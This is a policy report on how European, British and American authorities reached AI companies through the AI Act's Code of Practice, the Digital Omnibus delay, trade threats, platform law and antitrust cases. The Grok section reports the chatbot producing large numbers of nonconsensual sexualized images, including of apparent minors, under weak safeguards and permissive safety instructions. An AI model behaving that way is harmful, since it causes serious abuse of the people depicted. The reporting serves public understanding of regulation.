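Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, Europe's best-known lab. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Alibaba does not appear on the Commission's list.

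On July 18, 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, according to The Paypers, a trade outlet. The Commission had already said that signatories could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, 2025, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*), which weakens the second objection, but Meta still signed none of them.

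The American government had given every company an excuse not to sign the Code. Its diplomats objected to the draft in April 2025, and it accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed anyway. All three sell cloud services to European businesses that have to comply with the AI Act themselves, and those businesses can buy more easily from a supplier with a recognized way of proving compliance. Meta, which refused to sign, makes most of its money in Europe from advertising, so it had less to gain commercially from signing. In June 2026 it was also the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its refusal to sign the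 Code looks more like Meta's own policy than a benefit of owning several businesses.

### Whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny

The European Commission offered lighter oversight to companies that signed the Code. Its *General FAQ* explains that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that did not sign would have to demonstrate its compliance another way and could face more questions.

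No public evidence shows that Meta has received more of those questions under the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about security, outside testing and monitoring, but that others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). As a non-signatory, Meta may well have received such a request, but Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral gave no immediate answer when Euractiv asked. The Commission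 also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. These are the only companies known to have received follow-up questions, and both had signed the Code, so the Commission seems to have paid more attention to incidents than to refusals to sign.

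On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission opened that case in April 2024, more than a year before Meta refused the Code, so the case is not punishment for the refusal. The Commission has also ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while a competition case continues.

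Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, could be a better test. Meta claims that it matches ChatGPT and Claude on programming and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta has not said whether it will publish the weights, and that a genuinely open model is exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so if Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, publishing the weights will probably spare Meta little of that work.

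### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Member states gave final approval to its AI part on June 29, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, that part took effect on July 27, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun. The table compares the main changes with the proposal.

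| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and border control | Delay from August 2026 until standards were ready, or December 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | Delay until August 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Delay until February 2, 2027 for existing systems | Delay until December 2, 2026 |
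| Sexual images made without consent | No new ban | New ban |
| Duties on general-purpose models | No delay | No delay |

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the negotiators were stricter than the Commission on watermarks. They were also stricter on sexual images, which became a political issue after people used Grok to make them. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the AI Act's basic approach as unchanged.

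The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise AI products that companies build on their own models, and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. This affects integrated companies more than most. Google, for example, would deal with one regulator in Brussels for Gemini in its search engine, instead of authorities in 27 countries. But the Commission runs the AI Office and also enforces competition and platform law against Google, so a dispute in one area could more easily affect the others.

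### Who had asked for a delay

Both American and European companies wanted to delay the AI Act. In June 2025 the European arm of the trade group CCIA called on EU leaders to pause it, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies did the same. Their open letter, signed by the chiefs of ASML, Mistral and Airbus among others, asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP wanted the EU to go further than a pause and rewrite its rules on AI and data.

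Sweden's prime minister also called for a pause in June 2025. On November 18, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules, one day before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission had already written the proposal by then, so their statement cannot have led to it, but both governments had been complaining about the burden of digital regulation for months.

Records of meetings do little to separate these influences, because they list the participants and the subject but seldom what anyone asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying budgets in Brussels, counted 146 meetings between the technology industry and senior Commission officials in the first half of 2025. The public positions are more useful, and on the high-risk delay they are nearly identical. CCIA, ASML, Mistral and the French and German governments all got what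 they wanted.

CCIA and the European companies both wanted the pause to cover the general-purpose rules, but the Commission refused. Those rules matter most to the companies that build frontier models, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. The high-risk delay benefits banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe that buy AI or build it into their products. It also helps Microsoft and Google, which sell such customers software that might count as high-risk. But the two companies got no relief from the general-purpose rules, which were written specifically for companies like them.

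### What the United States threatened

Most of the American threats concerned laws other than the AI rules. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms, which the EU calls gatekeepers. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks to their users. Digital services taxes are national taxes on the revenue of large internet companies, and vary by country.

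| Date | American action | Main target | What Europe did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Diplomats objected to the draft Code of Practice | AI Act | Published the Code in July |
| August 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and platform laws | Fined Google €2.95 billion in September over advertising technology |
| Mid-December 2025 | The trade representative's office threatened nine named European firms with fees or restrictions | EU fines and digital laws in general | Replied that its rules apply equally to all companies |
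| December 23, 2025 | The State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans | Digital Services Act | Condemned the bans and kept the law |
| June 2026 | Trump threatened a 100% tariff | Digital taxes | Did not change its position |
| July 24, 2026 | Trump announced a trade investigation and a "substantial" tariff | Digital Markets Act | Began enforcing the AI Act's model rules in August |

The visa bans applied to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and to four people who run groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation. Breton had also overseen the AI Act, but the State Department justified the bans as a response to censorship of American speech online.

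The December threat to European firms is the closest the dispute has come to each side targeting the other's leading companies. The trade representative's office named Siemens, SAP, Spotify and Mistral, among others, as businesses that enjoy access to the American market, according to TechInformed. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, a republished Bloomberg story, reported that officials were preparing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs or other restrictions on countries whose trade practices it finds unfair. Mistral could have lost American customers because of the EU's decisions to fine Google and X, even though it had no part in them.

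On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, for favoring its own services in search and in its app store. The US trade representative said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation and predicted that the fines would "be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Associated Press, 2026).

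Google's spokesman thanked the administration for its "engagement". Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, also recalls Trump's account of a call in 2024 in which Apple's Tim Cook complained to him about European fines. The four companies she lists from Trump's post, Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, all own large platforms, and no stand-alone AI lab is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. These companies got the most help, but they also had the most to fear from European law. The help was therefore not purely an advantage of breadth, since a stand-alone lab would not have needed it.

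### Whether the threats worked

The Commission kept enforcing its laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) welcomed the July announcement but complained that the EU had "continued levying" fines despite years of American warnings (ITIF (2026)). In November 2026, the trade representative proposed a new 15 percent tariff on European goods, citing manufacturing practices rather than digital rules as the legal grounds, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The public can comment until January 5, 2027.

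Part of the problem was the legal basis. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, which relied on emergency powers. Section 301 is a firmer legal basis but requires an investigation first, which gives the EU time to wait or negotiate. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Americans, because companies that import European goods would have to pay the tariff.

The EU may nevertheless have quietly softened its approach. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April 2026 that his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The fine that followed in July was about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, while the law allows up to 10 percent. The Commission might have held back under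 American pressure, or it might have followed its usual practice of staying far below the maximum. There is better evidence of a retreat on taxes. The Commission left a proposed levy on digital companies out of its long-term budget plan in July 2025, while it was negotiating the trade deal.

### Two explanations for the delay

The delay to the AI Act could have been another quiet concession. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned Europeans against "excessive regulation" of AI. Shortly before the Commission published the Omnibus, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. If the Commission wanted to offer Washington something, a delay that European companies also wanted would have been easier to offer than dropping a fine against Google.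 US trade officials could then have won a concession on AI by making threats over the Digital Markets Act, even if nobody recorded the exchange.

The other explanation is that Europe was worried about its own economy. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness listed the AI Act among the burdens on innovative companies in September 2024, two months before Trump's election. The work needed to apply the law was also behind schedule. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, attributes businesses' anxiety about the August 2026 date to missing standards and technical guidelines. A company cannot easily show that its hiring software meets the law when the standard for testing it is unfinished. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the member states gave legal certainty and more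 consistent application as their reasons for the delay.

Europe's own worries explain more of the delay than American pressure does. They came first, and they fit the content of the law. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, delaying enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models would have made more sense, because the American government had specifically attacked them. Instead, the Commission began enforcing those rules nine days after Trump announced his investigation. American pressure may still have affected the timing, or made commissioners who already wanted a delay more confident that they could get one. The Financial Times report is good evidence that the two sides talked about the AI Act, but it does not show that the Commission would have kept the August 2026 date without American pressure.

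The administration also did not support every American developer equally. It blacklisted Anthropic and took the company's best models offline in the same year that it threatened Europe on behalf of Google and Apple. How far the administration protects a company abroad depends on that company's standing at home. The threats in the table did not prevent the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

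### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

Europe's reliance on American cloud services gives the companies that provide them bargaining power even without the threat of tariffs. In mid-2025 the market research firm Synergy Research estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, while European providers held about 15 percent. A government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on these services has reason to be wary of a serious conflict with the companies or the United States.

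The same dependence frightened some of these customers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. A 2018 American law allows courts to demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and in June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never reach American authorities without France's agreement.

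Europeans learned a similar lesson about AI when the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had just offered the EU. Anthropic had not changed its mind, so no contract term could have prevented the loss. A European buyer of any American model, including one from Google or Microsoft, has to allow for the same risk.

Some investment in European alternatives has begun. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. The following month, the Commission opened a tender for "sovereign" cloud services worth up to €180 million. These sums are small next to the budgets of the American companies, which are also competing for the new demand. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and a planned investment of €7.8 billion.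 Many customers may find this sufficient, even though Amazon is still subject to American law.

Europe will find it harder to add suppliers than the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon could switch to existing models, while most of the European alternatives would have to be built. Synergy found that European companies' share of the cloud market had hardly changed in several years. For now, American companies have the advantage because Europe depends on them. But each threat the US government makes on their behalf gives European customers another reason to pay for a backup. If enough customers do, the integrated companies have the most business to lose, because they sell Europe both cloud services and AI.

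American support could also weaken for political reasons. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the midterm elections in November. It hoped that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make an agreement easier to reach.

### Britain's different mix

The EU's digital laws don't apply in Britain, which has been less strict about AI. In July 2024 the Labour government promised to legislate on the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and by June they had postponed it by at least another year in favor of a broader law.

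During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies pledged to spend £31 billion in Britain, much of it on data centers. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion and Google for £5 billion. The companies announced the pledges seven months after the reported delay to the bill, so the pledges look more like a reward for friendly treatment, or an unrelated business decision, than something offered in exchange for the delay.

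Britain's competition authority was less accommodating. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the cloud market was not working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market, and recommended that the authority consider using its new powers over dominant digital firms against both. Microsoft announced its £22 billion investment less than two months later, so the finding evidently did not deter it. The government had already put pressure on the authority in January 2025, when it replaced the chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, because it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth.

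No known public document links the pledges to the cloud findings or the bill. The closest is the technology agreement the two governments signed during the visit, which combines cooperation on AI infrastructure with support for "pro-innovation" AI policy. The agreement is not binding and contains no promise about the bill, Amazon or Microsoft.

Britain's caution on AI also did not protect it from American demands on other subjects. It still has a digital services tax, which Ingham notes raised almost £360 million from American technology groups in its first year. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology agreement, partly out of frustration over that tax.

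## Grok and the use of platform law against an AI model

The US government threatens Europe over its platform laws. It also buys satellites and AI from Elon Musk, who controls X, a social network those laws cover. At the end of 2025, X users began asking the network's built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Britain and the EU had few AI rules they could enforce against the model, so regulators turned to their strict rules for large platforms. X restricted Grok within about two weeks.

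### From xAI to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired both Grok and X when it bought xAI in February 2026 (Le Fil IA, *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes*, 2026). A government that wanted to punish Musk over Grok could target SpaceX's much larger satellite business, but the main customer for SpaceX's defense work is the US government, not Britain or the EU.

X announced its main restrictions on Grok in January, when SpaceX was still a separate company under the same controlling owner. The later purchase increased SpaceX's exposure. Baltimore's March 24 complaint names SpaceX as a defendant alongside xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network (City of Baltimore, 2026).

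### The scale of the abuse

Grok let users alter a photograph with a short written request, and on X the result could appear in public. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from December 25 to January 1 that mentioned Grok. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center also estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualized images of children. The failure would be very serious even if these estimates were much too high.

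The company had done little to prevent it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### What X changed in January

| Date, 2026 | Official action | X's response |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | Paris prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X | Warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content |
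| January 5–11 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked for an explanation; Malaysia and Indonesia suspended Grok | Made public image generation a paid feature |
| January 12–15 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | Said it had blocked the Grok account on X from making intimate images of people |

X first held users responsible and did not change the model. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it, according to the company statement in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Its second response, the paid feature, did not satisfy governments either. Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026) reports that Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI, called it a "scam". Only the third response changed how Grok handled requests to undress someone.

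X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The geographic limit is good evidence that the law influenced X, because a company worried only about its reputation would have had less reason to make the rule depend on the user's location. It is harder to tell which authority prompted the change, because so many acted in the same few days. California's attorney general, for instance, opened an investigation on January 14.

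The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This shows that the safeguards were unreliable, but not how often they failed or how Grok behaves now. Ofcom tested Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled, but has not published the results. In its public statements, it has been careful to write that X "has said" it took measures.

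### The investigations and lawsuits

| Authority | Legal basis | First step, 2026 | Possible penalty | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | January 12 | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | January 26 | 6% of worldwide turnover | Open |
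| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | February 3 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | No known outcome |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | January 2 | Two years in prison and a €60,000 fine for the deepfake offense | No known charges over the images |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Orders to suspend access | By January 11 | Loss of the market | Access restored within weeks |
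| 35 US attorneys general | Joint letter | January 23 | None | Two of the signatories have sued |
| Baltimore | City lawsuit | March 24 | For the court to decide | No known ruling |
| Virginia and Oregon | State lawsuits | November 23 | In Virginia, up to $2,500 per violation | Newly filed |

The French case has become the most personal for Musk. Police searched X's Paris office on February 3 and prosecutors summoned him, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. By July, Canada had also found a violation of privacy law, according to Weisberger's *Elon Musk’s legal problems have gone international, so naturally he’s doing politics* (2026).

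A coalition of American attorneys general wanted changes to both the model and the platform. The Washington State Attorney General lists four demands: make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual images, remove the existing ones, act against the users who made them, and let X users decide whether Grok can edit their content. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coalition accepted that other AI services had similar problems but thought that Grok "merits special attention". The coalition argued that xAI had designed some of the behavior as "a feature, not a bug". MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026) reports that X had already announced its restrictions, but the coalition told the company that they were not enough.

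Virginia and Oregon had both signed the letter. Ten months later they filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They allege that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. According to Le Fil IA, the states also allege that Grok's safety instructions were to assume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant a minor, and that xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children tens of thousands of reports so incomplete that the center could not act on 90 percent of them.

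SpaceX replied that the users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). xAI had already sued one such user in Texas in July. This defense would be stronger if Grok had refused ordinary requests for deepfakes from the start. The states' case therefore depends heavily on what the company knew and chose before January, which later fixes cannot change.

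### How duties on X reached the model

Ofcom and the European Commission used nearly the same method:

1. X built Grok into its platform, so the images Grok made became content that X's users could see and share.
2. Both laws require a platform to assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it, even if an AI model made the content.
3. A platform that fails to do this can lose a share of its worldwide revenue. In Britain, a court can also order internet providers to block it, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw.
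4. The simplest way for X to reduce the risk was to change Grok, and Musk controlled both.

Neither regulator had to prove that it had authority over the model. Common ownership of X and Grok made it easier to change the model's behavior. If X had licensed a chatbot from OpenAI, it could have switched off the image feature, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to change how the model behaved.

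The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in January 2026, but the Digital Services Act gave it a similar power. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before launching them and sent the Commission a report. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X was required to include it. If the Commission agrees, any very large platform will have to assess a chatbot before adding it.

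Ofcom's strongest threat, a blocking order, became much weaker once X changed Grok. Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety group, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can fine a company for a past breach but can seek a blocking order only while a breach continues. X therefore had a good reason to act quickly even if it expected to contest the fine. Ofcom has asked for the power to seek orders against services that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again.

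### The same model outside X

People could also use Grok through its own app and website, which allows an unusually close comparison because the developer and the technology were the same in both places. Ofcom (2026) announced on February 3 that it could investigate images that spread on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mostly covers search engines, pornography and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and makes images without searching the web largely falls outside the Act's duties on illegal content.

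Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records this as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That is an overstatement, because Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule that requires services publishing pornography to check users' ages.

A lab that offered an identical model only through its own app or programming interface would have faced fewer of these laws.

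| Law | Grok inside X | The same model without a social network |
|---|---|---|
| UK duties on illegal content | Apply | Mostly do not apply, unless users can share the images within the service or find them through search |
| UK age checks for pornography | Apply | Apply if the service can generate pornography |
| EU duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Apply | Apply only if the service counts as a very large platform or search engine |
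| UK and EU data protection law | Applies | Applies |
| State consumer protection law | Applies | Applies |
| EU ban on AI tools for undressing people, from December 2, 2026 | Applies | Applies |

Only some of the legal pressure on Musk involves X, but that part came early and carries some of the largest penalties. Ofcom's investigation began more than ten months before Virginia sued. In this respect the case fits the prediction that breadth makes a company more vulnerable, since regulators could put pressure on Grok through X in a way they could not with a stand-alone lab.

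However, some of the difference reflects greater harm. An image that a chatbot shows to one user can still hurt the person in it if the user shares it, but Grok could show it to strangers immediately. A stand-alone lab might have faced less action partly because it did less harm. Data protection law came closest to treating the two versions of Grok alike. The Information Commissioner is investigating both xAI and X, including how xAI developed Grok and how X deployed it.

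### American support for Musk's companies

Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech when Ofcom opened its case, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*. His supporters in Washington included Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who threatened to propose sanctions on Britain if it banned X, and Sarah Rogers, a State Department under secretary, who said that nothing was off the table. Other American politicians took the opposite side. Eight senators wrote to X and other AI companies on January 13 to ask about sexualized images, and the 35 attorneys general came from both parties.

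The clearest federal help came later, in a different case. In December 2025 the Commission had fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts to trust. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that on September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's attempt to have a European court annul the fine. It was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after it asked in July to join a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data center. The department argued that the Commission was trying to regulate companies outside its jurisdiction. That argument would apply equally well to the Grok investigation, though it is much easier to make in a dispute about checkmarks than in one about images of children.

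Musk kept his defense business despite the scandal. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. The May agreements followed, and Grok launched on the unclassified portal in August.

SpaceX's satellites do not entirely explain this, since OpenAI won a place too, and a supplier that accepted any lawful use was not in conflict with the Pentagon over Grok's images. The federal government never had to choose between restricting Grok and keeping Starshield, so the case does not show what it would have done if it had wanted a concession from Musk.

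### Whether regulators held back

American pressure did not prevent either investigation. The Commission opened the Grok case about five weeks after the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton. When the Justice Department backed X in September, a Commission spokesman said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

Both cases have moved slowly, and neither regulator has reached even a provisional decision on the images. The regulators may be wary of offending Washington, but these investigations usually take a long time. The Commission took two years to issue its first fine against X, and if it takes as long with Grok, a decision will come in early 2028.

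On October 14 Ofcom dropped part of its case for now. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X immediately fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator would therefore concentrate on illegal content and make no findings on the duties to protect children. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that started the investigation, and the duties covering intimate images and child abuse material remain in the case, so the decision was less of a concession to X than it looks. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

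X has conceded more than Musk's public statements suggest. Besides changing Grok and its age checks, it agreed with Ofcom in May to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in the case that led to the €120 million fine. X continued to fight the fine itself. Musk's access to the White House may have made X more willing to challenge European regulators' penalties in court, but it evidently did not make X confident enough to ignore those regulators.

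### What platform law cannot reach

Large platforms are only part of the problem. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for sexualized deepfakes of members of the European Parliament. They found that about one in six of the women appeared in such material or had pages associating them with it. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside Europe, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Europe's platform law also sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, whereas the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours. The EU's new ban on undressing tools partly closes this gap because it applies directly to the AI system. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing the existing ones.

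Platform law is much less useful against the dangers that led Washington to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Someone who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a computer network may never post anything on a platform, so a regulator of online content would have nothing to investigate. Neither Ofcom's duties nor the Commission's case against X would require a developer to secure a model's weights or test its hacking capabilities before releasing it through a programming interface.

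Platform law also does little to regulate training. Plaintiffs have accused xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, but no court is known to have ruled on the allegation. Removing every illegal image from X would not resolve it or change what the model had learned. The British data protection investigation could examine some of this because it covers the personal data used to develop Grok, but data protection law would apply to xAI even if Musk had never bought X.

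## Competition cases that reached Google's and Meta's AI assistants

Competition law reached AI assistants much as platform law reached Grok, through businesses Google and Meta had owned for years. An American lawsuit over Google's search engine now limits the deals Google can make to distribute Gemini. In Europe, a dispute over WhatsApp affects which chatbots people can use in the app. Neither case concerns the safety of the models, so a government that wanted to use one to make AI safer would have to offer the company a trade.

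### The monopoly finding against Google

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Lima-Strong (2025) recalls in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that little then suggested AI would become one of the biggest factors in the case. The suit was about Google's deals with browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung, and carriers such as Verizon, which made its search engine the default. According to the California Lawyers Association, these deals were exclusive, formally or in effect, and kept Bing and DuckDuckGo out of the main channels through which people reach a search engine.

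A search engine improves by learning from what its users search for and click on, so the one with the most users gets the best data. Better results bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for the next round of deals to make it the default search engine. The Department of Justice (2025) calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle of monopolization". In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising.

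### What the court ordered

Mehta held a second trial, on remedies, in 2025 and ruled on September 2. The table lists the government's main requests and what his decision on each meant for AI products.

| Request | Decision | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused | Google can keep building Gemini into Chrome |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused | Google keeps the operating system through which many people reach Gemini |
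| End to exclusive distribution deals | Granted | Covers the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as search and Chrome |
| End to all payments for placement | Refused for now | Google can pay phone makers to preload Gemini if the deal is not exclusive |
| Data from Google's search engine | Granted in part | AI companies can qualify to receive it |

Mehta wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for Chrome and Android, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* (2025). Alphabet's shares rose more than 6 percent after the ruling. Mehta worried that banning Google's payments would harm companies such as Apple that receive them, but said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

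Google has to provide qualifying competitors with some information about its search index, some user data, search results, and text advertisements. This access matters to AI companies because a chatbot needs a search index to answer questions about recent events. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names OpenAI, Microsoft, and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their qualification each year. OpenAI could therefore gain from a lawsuit that only a company with a dominant search engine could have faced.

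### How AI made the remedy both broader and milder

Mehta extended the remedy to AI because chatbots that draw on search results do a similar job to a search engine. If Google could buy exclusive placement for Gemini, it could repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta relied on an earlier case against Microsoft to hold that a remedy can cover a neighboring market if the effects of the illegal conduct could spread there.

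He also treated AI as a reason for restraint. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that threatened traditional search, and a court has less reason to break up a monopoly that may soon lose customers anyway. But he was cautious about how soon that might happen, and acknowledged in the ruling that no rival had yet taken market share from Google, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*.

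These two uses of the same evidence are compatible. Chatbots can compete with Google only if people can easily get them, and without the ban on exclusive deals, Google might have bought exclusive rights to the best places to offer them. The remedy still depends on the new competition, and it will look too weak if people keep using Google as before. AI probably had less to do with Google keeping Chrome than Mehta's remark suggests, because Google had not used Chrome to break the law, and that would have counted against a sale even without chatbots.

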